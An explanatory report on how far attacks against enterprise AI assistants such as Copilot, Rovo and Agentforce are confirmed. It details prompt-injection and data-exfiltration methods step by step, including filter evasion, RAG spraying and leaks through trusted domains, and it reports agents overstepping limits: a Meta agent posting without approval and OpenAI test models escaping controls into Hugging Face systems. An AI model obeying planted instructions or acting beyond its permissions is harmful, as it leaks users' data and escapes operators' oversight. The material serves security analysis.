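# Evidence of real attacks on enterprise AI assistants and business agents

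## What counts as a confirmed attack on an enterprise AI assistant?

An enterprise AI assistant, often called a "copilot", is a language-model product that answers employees' questions using company data such as mail, files and chats. A business agent is a language-model system that acts for a company through tools, for example by updating customer records, answering support requests or changing code. Many products now do both. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can turn such systems against the company that runs them, but victims, vendors and incident responders have confirmed far fewer real attacks. Public discussion tends to mix these demonstrations with confirmed attacks, and it often includes events in which nobody attacked an assistant.

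### What assistants and agents can reach

Rovo, the assistant of the software company Atlassian, illustrates what data an enterprise assistant can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (August 2026) reports that Rovo works across Atlassian's products (Jira, Confluence and Bitbucket) and connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Atlassian's catalogue of connectors covers more than 50 platforms. When asked what it could read, Rovo also listed relational databases, uploaded files, web pages and archives. Such an assistant usually works with the permissions of the employee using it, so an outsider who manages to steer it doesn't need the employee's password.

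An AI assistant's ability to act matters as much as its ability to read. Salesforce Einstein, an AI system built into a widely used customer database, can update contact details without a person typing them in. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, demonstrated an attack on Einstein in August 2025. His team planted text in the database by filling in a form on the target company's website. When a sales representative later asked Einstein a routine question about her latest cases, Einstein read the planted records and replaced all the customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attackers controlled. Later mail to those customers would have gone to the attackers first. Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025.

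### Why outside text can give orders

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, so a mail program can display the words "delete all files" without deleting anything. A language model has no such separation. The product around it combines the operator's standing instructions, the employee's question and any documents found by a search into one long text, and the model works out its answer from the whole. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give the operator and the user priority, but the model learns this only as a tendency, and no mechanism inside it guarantees the result. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) identifies the root cause of attacks on language models in general as the system's inability to reliably tell the instructions its user typed from those that arrive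 by another route.

Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Adam Gavish (2026) of Google's generative AI security team wrote that the technique may work without any input from the user and that it is not a problem that can be solved once and then set aside.

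In a hypothetical case, a pump manufacturer gives its sales staff an assistant that can read the shared inbox, search the firm's quotations and send email. A stranger emails to ask for a price list and adds a paragraph below the signature in white text on a white background. The hidden paragraph tells any assistant summarising the message to first collect the firm's open quotations and email them to a certain address. When a saleswoman later asks the assistant to summarise the week's enquiries, it fetches this email with the others, and the hidden paragraph enters the model's input as plain text like the rest. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, the assistant searches the quotations with the saleswoman's permissions, emails them to that address and gives her a normal summary. Security specialists call this kind of theft exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation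 to a place the attacker controls.

Researchers at Miggo Security used a calendar invitation to carry out a very similar attack on Google's Gemini, as *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes. The planted text sat in the invitation's description until the user asked an innocent question about the day's meetings. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups, and gave the user a harmless reply. Read-only access to the calendar would have stopped Gemini from leaking the data this way.

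Whether a model follows hostile instructions depends on how they are worded, the model version and the filters around it. Zenity distinguishes soft boundaries, such as extra training and statistical filters, from hard boundaries, which are technical restrictions that make a given action impossible. The Decoder reports Zenity's view that hard boundaries reliably stop some attacks but also make the product less useful, so vendors under competitive pressure often relax them. Where there are only soft boundaries, a hostile email in an inbox doesn't show whether the assistant acted on it, which is why this report grades the evidence.

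### Four grades of evidence

A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out, with permission or on their own accounts, to show that it works. A good report names the product, gives the planted text or at least the method, and records what the assistant did, so that others can repeat the test. The researchers know these details first-hand, and the vendor corroborates them when it reproduces the flaw or issues a fix. Bargury's attack on Einstein reaches this grade, as does EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data. A demonstration shows whether an attack is possible against a given product on a given date, but not whether any criminal has tried it.

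An observed attempt is a hostile instruction that somebody finds in real circulation, with no proof that any system obeyed it. The source must reproduce the text, say where it was found, and give some reason to think its author was neither a researcher nor a joker. Security companies are well placed to do this because they have telemetry, the activity data they collect automatically from the systems they run or protect. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes a clear example. A web page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount carried hidden text for AI systems that check advertisements. The text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the content, and it repeated the word "APPROVED" several times. Unit 42 put the case under a heading about the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but wrote in the same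 passage that it knew of no confirmed instance of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in use. The researchers had found the page on the open web, and only a company that ran an ad checker on it could know whether the hidden text worked.

Unit 42 rated the severity of the attacks it found by what the attackers intended, because it could see little about which ones succeeded. A "critical" rating therefore doesn't mean that an attack worked.

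Confirming that an agent obeyed an attacker requires linking two records. One must show that the hostile text reached the model while the system was in real use. The other must show that the agent then followed the text's instructions, and that nothing the user or operator wanted would explain the action. Outsiders rarely see either. The company that runs the agent holds the log of its actions, the vendor may hold the model's inputs and outputs, and an incident responder may get access to both. Even they can miss an attack. In the attack on Rovo that the security company Varonis demonstrated, all the steps could run inside a single agent task, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the audit trail then looked like ordinary research activity. Attackers also know what happened, but they have reasons to boast, so their claims need support from the company, the vendor or a responder.

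An agent can obey an attacker without causing harm. For example, the pump firm's assistant might send the quotations as the stranger wished, but a filter on outgoing mail might hold the message. To establish harm, a source must show that data reached the attacker, a record changed, money moved or a service stopped. It must also show that the agent's action caused the damage, rather than, say, a password stolen in the same week. The victim and its incident responders can do that. Customers whose data turns up for sale can confirm the loss, but rarely how the attacker got the data.

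An attack counts as confirmed exploitation when a first-hand source (the victim, vendor or incident responder) reports that an unauthorised outsider got a system in real use to follow their instructions, even if no harm resulted. A journalist who has read the victim's incident report passes on first-hand evidence, but further articles that cite the journalist add no new evidence.

Two official schemes come close to these grades. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out the conditions for entry. A flaw needs a CVE (an entry in the public register of known software vulnerabilities), reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count as exploitation. CISA classes an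 attack as an attempt rather than a success if the attacker runs code on a system that turns out not to be vulnerable, or breaks into a honeypot (a decoy set up to catch intruders). But both attempts and successes qualify as "active exploitation", so a place in the catalogue does not by itself show that an attack succeeded. The scheme also fits assistants poorly, because it defines exploitation as the use of malicious code, and the stranger's email to the pump firm contains only ordinary English.

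The other scheme belongs to MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes the September 2025 release, which gave each technique one of three maturity levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that users can now filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from mature ones. The scale helps defenders decide what to prepare for, but it is less useful for counting attacks because it rates techniques rather than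 individual events. A single incident makes a technique "realized", and the label does not record whether the victim's system followed the attacker's instructions or what the victim lost.

### Two classes of attack

In an attack through instructions, the AI system itself carries out what the attacker's text tells it to do. An attack on surrounding software targets the credentials, plug-ins, platform or database around the AI system, and does not depend on fooling the model. You can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the attack would still work if the model ignored the attacker's text. The email to the pump firm would fail, but a thief with a stolen access token would still succeed, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025, when intruders used tokens from a sales chat product to copy data from its customers' accounts.

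The Hacker News article on the Gemini calendar attack also describes a software attack, which would not require writing anything to persuade the model. Researchers at the security company XM Cyber found that a person with few permissions in Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running agents, could take over a much more powerful service identity. The intruder could then read every chat session and the model's stored memories.

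Some attacks use a software feature to deliver instructions that the model then follows. RovoBlast, the Varonis attack on Rovo, relied on a feature that let a web link fill in the assistant's chat box. When an employee clicked the link, the attacker's text entered the employee's logged-in session. The attack then depended on Rovo following the text's instructions to retrieve internal material and post it outside the company, so RovoBlast belongs with the attacks through instructions. Varonis had earlier used the same kind of link against Microsoft's Copilot, in an attack named Reprompt. The Hacker News noted that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it provides little evidence about enterprise assistants, despite the nearly identical product names.

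A single total for both classes would mislead companies about what they need to fix. Losing data through a stolen token doesn't show whether a company's assistant resists hostile text, and new credentials won't make the model harder to deceive. Evidence of the stolen token is in sign-in and access logs, while evidence of the email attack is in the record of what the agent read and did. For an attack on surrounding software, the test is whether the intruder got in rather than whether an agent obeyed.

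### Events that belong to neither class

The first cases to exclude are those in which criminals or spies use AI as a tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, that used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic validated a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The case resembles prompt injection because the operators deceived the model, posing as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing. But they were running Claude themselves, from their own accounts, and according to Anthropic's report no victim's assistant took orders from them. The intrusions show what attackers can do with AI, but not how often attackers succeed against a company's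 own AI.

Agents also cause damage without an attacker. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026) describes one case, drawing on internal communications and an incident report from Meta. An engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee then acted on the flawed advice, and for about two hours engineers without authorisation could access sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the event "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone had exploited the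 access or made data public, and that the agent's post was labelled as AI-generated.

The Meta case is a well-attested security failure, but no outsider was involved. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, still lists it as *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). That is reasonable for a monitor of AI incidents in general, but anyone who treats its total as a count of attacks will wrongly include this case. Details also drift between accounts, even when they all go back to one original report. The entry's machine-written explanation refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", whereas The Information had described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

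Agents that break out of tests are the newest source of confusion about what counts as an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July, so both companies have confirmed it first-hand. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", and the case is left out for that reason. Messages from other agents did sway some of the models, which resembles prompt injection, but those messages came from inside the same evaluations. If a stranger's web page had triggered the agents' actions, the case would count as a very grave attack through instructions.

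The table applies the grades and classes to these cases and to the invented email.

| Event | Class | Grade | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the pump firm, sent by the firm's own testers | Through instructions | Demonstration | The firm gave permission |
| The same email from a stranger, before the assistant reads it | Through instructions | Observed attempt | No system has acted on it |
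| The assistant mails the quotations, but a filter holds them | Through instructions | Agent obeyed | The firm's logs link the email to the action |
| The quotations reach the stranger | Through instructions | Harm followed | The firm traces the loss to the assistant |
| Planted records in Salesforce Einstein | Through instructions | Demonstration | Researchers ran it and Salesforce confirmed a fix |
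| Hidden text for AI ad checkers | Through instructions | Observed attempt | Nobody has confirmed a success |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Neither | Not counted | The attackers used AI as their own tool |
| Meta data exposure | Neither | Not counted | There was no attacker |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Neither | Not counted | No outsider instructed the agents |

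## What have researchers shown can be done to these assistants?

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It makes a good full example because the team published the whole attack chain and explained how they got past each defence. Ravia (2025) gave the team's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later set out the timeline and the assumptions behind the attack in *EchoLeak*. The flaw is publicly registered as CVE-2025-32711.

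### EchoLeak, step by step

The attacker needed to know only an employee's email address. Copilot takes questions only from employees, but it searches their mailboxes, so anyone who can send them mail can put text where Copilot will read it. Microsoft had a filter called XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack), meant to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a request to the human recipient, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Office mail is full of requests, so the filter had little to distinguish this email from the rest. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real prompt injections to train such filters on.

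A hostile email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it from the mailbox. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches mail, files and chats for related material and adds what it finds to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many such search systems turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An email on a single subject would therefore come up only for questions on that subject. Aim Labs wrote one long email with many sections, each headed with a common office topic such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the hostile instructions under every heading. If the search cut the email into pieces, each piece would match a different set of questions. Aim Labs called this technique "RAG spraying".

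Aim Labs also considered a subtler way to make the email match searches on many topics, which was to add random misspellings. These might leave a text readable to the model while changing the numbers that the search relies on. In a test with one of OpenAI's text encoders, the similarity between a text and its misspelled copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Two texts on unrelated subjects, greeting cards and the philosophy of science, scored higher than that. But the team did not know which encoder Copilot used, so it relied on the plain headings, which were enough to make Copilot fetch the email for questions on various topics. The search worked as Microsoft had designed it, and no filter failed at this step. Reddy and Gujral still count this retrieval as a breach of least privilege (the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires), because Copilot placed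 a stranger's text beside internal documents.

The model then followed the email's instructions, which were to find the most sensitive item in the documents and conversation around it and write that item into a web address. Nothing in Copilot prevented text from outside the company from directing the use of data from inside it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and regards it as the core of the attack. The email could expose only what was in the model's context at that moment, which meant the chat history, the documents fetched for the question and some preloaded details such as the user's name. An employee who asked about parental leave would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a planned acquisition.

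Copilot could not send email by itself, so an attacker had to get the data out inside a web address. When a browser requests an address, the server can record all of it, including any text added to the end. Microsoft also had a filter that deleted outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. Aim Labs used that variant to build a working attack, but it required the employee to click the link.

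Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, which the browser loads as soon as an answer appears, so the user no longer had to click. The Copilot page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material, initially blocked the image because the attacker's domain was not on it. Aim Labs then searched the Microsoft domains on the list for a way around the policy. A SharePoint service would fetch an outside address on the user's behalf, but only after the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service did the same without any invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the stolen text on to the attacker's server.

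The employee would have noticed at most a broken image. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but the email told its recipient never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its sources.

Security specialists call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still requires the employee to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral list occasional use of Copilot among the conditions for the attack, and they also assume that the email gets past the company's spam filter.

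Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The research came out on 11 June, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also records. The flaw was in a real product in wide use, but the only known attackers were the researchers. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and their introduction describes it as a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but their timeline includes no theft.

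EchoLeak was also less new than the word "first" suggests. In a blog note on Ravia's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. One of these was against the same assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher showed in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot fetch data from the inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. That attack required the user to click the link. Aim Labs removed the need for a click and made the email come up for many different questions.

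### Links that ask the question for the user

Varonis found a different method of attack, which uses links like those behind RovoBlast that open the assistant with the chat box already filled in. If the assistant also submits the question automatically, an employee who clicks an attacker's link has in effect typed the attacker's text. Training the model to give the user priority then offers no protection, because the model receives that text as the user's message.

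Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) applied the idea in January 2026 to Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer product. A safeguard removed private data from web addresses before Copilot opened them, but it checked only the first request. The researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request went through with the data intact. The attacker's server could then reply with a further instruction, receive the answer and send another, even after the user had closed the chat. These later instructions came from the server, so nobody could have found them by inspecting the original link. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers took the user's name, location and details of events mentioned in earlier chats during their tests.

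Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but five months later the same team reported that the same kind of link worked on the enterprise product's search function. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026), the researchers say this surprised them because they had expected additional safeguards in the enterprise version.

SearchLeak exploited a delay in Microsoft's safeguard, which turned any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text only once the answer was complete. Answers appear on the screen piece by piece, and the browser loaded the attacker's image while the rest was still arriving. The content security policy blocked unknown domains, as it had with EchoLeak, but the attack again got around it through a permitted Microsoft service, in this case Bing. Bing can look up an image from its address, so the browser contacted Bing, and Bing fetched the attacker's address with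 the stolen text in it.

The published attack text stole the title of one email, which in the example contained a security code. Varonis says that an attacker could also have reached calendars, SharePoint documents and OneDrive files, because Copilot search covers everything the user may open. That is a reasonable inference from how the product works, but the post documents the theft of the email title in much more detail than access to the other data.

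Varonis published two further findings in August 2026. In *RovoBlast* (2026), the data left Atlassian's Rovo through a built-in agent that browses websites for research. The team needed hardly any tricks to get round safeguards. The address of a Rovo chat normally includes an identifier for the customer's organisation, but an attacker could leave this blank, and Atlassian would redirect the user to their own organisation. A single link could therefore have worked against employees of many companies.

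Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the other August finding, also targeted Copilot Personal. A link could fill in a question there, but the user still had to press Enter. The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a link could not submit a question on its own, and eventually one of its answers revealed an undocumented setting that allowed this. With that setting in the link, a single click could start a search of the user's connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar accounts. In one test, Copilot retrieved the body of an email that contained a password. In a separate attack, hidden text on a web page planted a lasting instruction in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page.

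CoSnitch targets Copilot Personal, a consumer product, although the opening of the CoSnitch post describes the attack as taking data "from enterprises". United Nations University treats the flaw as a consumer one. A company would be exposed if its employees connected work accounts to their personal assistants. Some employees surely do that, but this is a different risk from a flaw in an assistant the company bought.

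### Documents and web forms

A shared document can carry an attacker's instructions, as the email did in EchoLeak. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up on the blog Embrace The Red of a 2026 conference talk by the security researcher who runs it, explains the flaw CVE-2026-24299. In the demonstration, a user opened a Word document from someone else and typed a two-word greeting to Copilot. Instructions in the document made Copilot search the user's mailbox for a particular email and build a small web page that put the email's contents into the address of a font. When the browser tried to load the font, it sent the contents to the attacker's server.

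Microsoft had foreseen part of this. Copilot removed ordinary images from such pages but not style sheets, which can also load material from elsewhere, and the list of permitted domains was looser for fonts than for images. Copilot also showed the page as code by default, which prevented it from loading anything, but the researcher added a request to show the preview and Copilot switched to it. The attack worked in Word on the desktop and in the web versions of Word and Excel.

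The same researcher made the theft continue by exploiting Copilot's long-term memory, which Microsoft had switched on by default. A document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein contained an instruction to store a new "preference" once the user replied to a follow-up question. Copilot's summary ended by asking whether the information had been helpful, and answering either yes or no triggered the instruction. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password or code into a chat, Copilot displayed it in a way that sent it to the attacker. Microsoft reported this part fixed on 6 December 2025, three months before it closed the font route.

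Sales systems accept messages from strangers because companies want to hear from potential customers. Bargury's attack on Salesforce Einstein began with a form on the target's website. So did ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma Security found in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that ForcedLeak affected any organisation that used Agentforce with the Web-to-Lead feature, which turns website enquiries into sales records. The attacker put instructions into an enquiry, and an employee later asked the agent to process it. Customer data could then be sent to a web domain that Salesforce still trusted although its registration had expired, so an outsider could register it. Salesforce secured the domain again and introduced an enforced list of trusted addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed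 CRM Data*.

In 2026 another company, Capsule Security, reported a further attack on Agentforce, which it called PipeLeak, through the same kind of enquiry form. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described". Salesforce also made human confirmation the default before an agent acts by email.

AppOmni, a company that secures business software, tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal requests. In 2025 it showed that text planted in a record could lead the agent reading it to recruit a second, more powerful agent. Agents could find and call one another by default, and they worked with the permissions of the employee who had started the task, which were often wider than those of the person who had planted the text. ServiceNow did not dispute AppOmni's technical account but said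 the behaviour was intended, so customers who consider it unsafe must change the settings themselves.

| Demonstration | Entry point | What the user does | Data reached | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Asks Copilot a question | Material in the model's input | Reported January 2025, fixed May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Website enquiry form | Asks the agent to process the enquiry | Customer records | Reported 28 July 2025, fixed by 8 September 2025 |
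| ServiceNow agents | Text in a record | Starts an agent on a task | Records open to that user | None, as the vendor called it intended |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Link | Clicks once | Name, location, chat history | Fixed by January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24299, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Shared document | Types anything to Copilot | Email contents | Reported 16 October 2025, fixed 5 March 2026 |
| PipeLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Website enquiry form | Asks the agent to review the enquiry | Customer records | Specific scenario fixed in 2026 |
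| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Clicks once | Email titles, with wider access claimed | Fixed by June 2026 |
| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | Link | Clicks once | Atlassian and connected services | Fixed by August 2026 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Link | Clicks once | Connected mail, files and calendar | Reported December 2025, fixed 18 August 2026 |

### What the fixes changed

Fixes whose details are public usually block one way for an attack to get in or one way for data to get out. Noma reported ForcedLeak 17 days after Salesforce had fixed the Einstein flaw. Similarly, after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, researchers got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through fonts and then through Bing.

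Embrace The Red's explanation for this pattern is that an assistant becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". An enterprise assistant has the first two by design, since it would be of little use without mail and shared documents. Because planted text can still sway the model, sending information out is the only part that a vendor can realistically block with a firm rule, and most fixes target that part.

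But it is also hard to block the routes by which data leaves. Microsoft relied on domain lists that differed from one host application to the next, and some entries belonged to test environments or appeared to come from individual employees. Varonis reports that in SearchLeak, Copilot had no direct internet access, yet the data still left through the browser and a trusted service. Embrace The Red recommends a stricter rule that Google and OpenAI have adopted, under which an assistant opens an address on its own only if the company's search index already lists it as public. A new address containing stolen text would fail that check. The blog's author says the rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because he has found ways to leak small amounts of data despite it.

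Severity scores are a poor guide to how exposed a company is. ForcedLeak received 9.4 on CVSS, a common ten-point scale for rating software flaws. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale, though the flaw's CVSS score was 6.5, or medium. CoSnitch, a flaw in a consumer product, scored 8.8, higher than SearchLeak, which exposed company mailboxes. The scores are based on technical properties, such as how much an attacker must do and what the flaw gives access to, and not on how many companies an attacker could reach or whether anyone has tried.

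### The McKinsey database

In a widely reported 2026 case, the security firm CodeWall said it had reached the database behind Lilli, the in-house AI assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. It attacked the surrounding software rather than deceiving the model, using SQL injection, a decades-old technique in which an attacker sends a web application input that the database runs as a command.

Lilli was also a working system at a real company, whereas researchers usually test assistants on accounts they control, with data they have planted. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about McKinsey's web security, but it doesn't show whether Lilli would have followed instructions in a hostile document.

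Critics also questioned how much access CodeWall had proved. Listing a database's tables or counting its rows shows that a serious hole exists, but claims that a tester could read or change the contents each need their own evidence. The distinction matters for an assistant's database because it may hold both employees' conversations and the model's standing instructions. Someone who could rewrite those instructions would control the assistant without any prompt injection.

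### From a working path to a working attack

There is strong evidence that the main attacks in the table could work, because the researchers who found them published their methods and the vendors fixed the flaws. For example, Microsoft reproduced the font attack on 12 November 2025, and GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates the official record to 19 March 2026. The date of a test matters because these products change constantly. Embrace The Red reports that consumer Copilot consistently blocked the researcher's document when he repeated an attack a few weeks before his talk. Microsoft told him that it had reproduced the attack some months earlier but no longer could. He suspects that new filters were responsible.

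How often the attacks work is much less clear. The researchers' posts on Copilot and Rovo give no success rate over repeated trials, though Varonis writes that one click was "usually" enough against Rovo, and Ravia reports that Copilot fetched the EchoLeak email for various topics. Models can respond differently to the same request, so a video of one success doesn't show whether a method works nearly always or a third of the time. The lower rate might be enough for a criminal who can send ten thousand emails, but a spy with one chance at one executive would need a more reliable method.

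Attacking an unfamiliar company is harder than attacking a test account. In the Word demonstration, the researcher knew the subject line of the email he wanted. An outsider would have to guess, or ask for something general like passwords and hope that the search returned something useful. The assistant's search would also have to select the planted email from among thousands of genuine ones. Ravia's long email reduced the need to know what employees would ask, and he writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have stopped the attack. Link attacks do not require the search to select a planted email, so they are the easiest to move from a test account to an unfamiliar company.

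Criminals may or may not want to use such attacks, since anyone who can persuade an employee to click a link could instead use a familiar method, such as a fake sign-in page that collects a password. Attacking through the assistant has advantages, because the link leads to a genuine Microsoft or Atlassian address and the theft needs no password. But a vendor can block the attack for all customers at once, and a stolen password may give access to far more than one assistant's answers.

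A demonstration also cannot show that nobody else had found the flaw. EchoLeak remained unfixed for about four months after Aim Labs reported it, the font route for nearly five and CoSnitch for about eight, and each had existed for some unknown time before that. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Varonis saw no sign of anyone using CoSnitch. Waiting for a fix before publishing protects customers from the exact attack described, but publication still teaches others the method. Varonis took its own link technique from the consumer Copilot to the enterprise one in five months, and anyone who read the Reprompt post in January 2026 could have tried the same.

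## What does a vendor know when it reports no exploitation?

Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak had affected no customers is typical of the evidence about hosted assistants. The vendor runs the servers and holds most of the records, so the public often has only the vendor's statement to rely on. The reliability of that statement depends on how the vendor reached its conclusion.

A vendor could truthfully write "we have no evidence of exploitation" in four quite different situations:

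- No customer has complained.
- Engineers searched the telemetry for traces of the attack and found none.
- The records that would show an attack never existed, or the vendor has deleted them, so no search could have found anything.
- Nobody looked.

A vendor has real evidence that no attack took place only if it has searched records that would show one. A lack of complaints means little with these flaws, because an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a broken image and had no reason to report it.

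### Microsoft's statements on three flaws

Microsoft used its firmest wording about EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes a spokesperson who thanked Aim Security for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". This implies that no customers were affected, a claim that a lack of evidence alone would not support. The spokesperson did not mention whether anyone had checked Microsoft's records, which records they had checked, or what period those records covered. Microsoft's official advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists "Exploited" as "No", also without giving a reason.

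Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, similarly indicated that the evidence gathered suggested no customers had been affected. But Aim could not read Microsoft's logs, so unless Microsoft showed him its findings, his view adds no independent evidence.

Microsoft did not say whether Reprompt had been exploited. Its spokesperson told SecurityWeek, in *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*, that the company had "rolled out protections that address the scenario described" and was working on further safeguards. Varonis, which found the flaw, did not report any real attacks or rule them out. Two days after the fix, the security company Malwarebytes wrote in *Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) that there was no evidence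 of exploitation in the wild "so far", but it did not explain whose evidence it meant.

Three reports on SearchLeak contain similar-sounding assurances that mean different things. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports, without quoting Microsoft directly, that the company says there is no evidence of malicious use. This is the only one of the three assurances that concerns what Microsoft knows. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* says only that Varonis presented a proof of concept and not exploitation it had observed. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, by Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, uses the Hacker News article as its source. It says there had been no reports of active exploitation, which describes only what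 had been reported publicly.

These statements do not show which of the four situations applied to any of the three flaws. For EchoLeak, the most likely basis for Microsoft's statement seems to be some search of telemetry, since a large company would take a risk if, without checking, it told a business magazine that no customers were harmed. But that is a guess about how Microsoft behaves, and nobody outside the company can test it.

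### What the host of a service can search

The vendor of a hosted assistant handles every question, search and answer, and can compare activity across all its customers. Each customer sees only its own mailboxes and network traffic, plus whatever logs the vendor provides.

In two of the three attacks, the stolen text also had to leave through another Microsoft service, Teams in EchoLeak and Bing in SearchLeak. If those services logged the outside addresses they fetched, Microsoft could look for requests that began on a Copilot page and ended at an unfamiliar domain. Varonis advises customers to watch for Copilot search links that contain web code or instructions to put data into an image address. Only Microsoft could check for such links across all customers, since each customer can monitor only its own staff.

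The difference between what the vendor and the user could see was greater with Reprompt. Varonis explains that monitoring tools on the user's device would miss the theft, but Microsoft ran Copilot and could record its exchange with the attacker's server.

A vendor can search for past attacks only as far back as its records go. Suppose the vendor of the pump manufacturer's assistant learns of a flaw that has existed for fourteen months, and it keeps detailed logs for 90 days. A search that finds nothing then covers about a fifth of the time someone could have used the flaw. Watching for an attack as it happens is easier than reconstructing one, and Microsoft could have watched for this one after it received Aim's report in January 2025. Goldman writes that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May, so for several months it knew the method while the flaw was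 still open. Microsoft has not said whether it monitored for the attack during that time.

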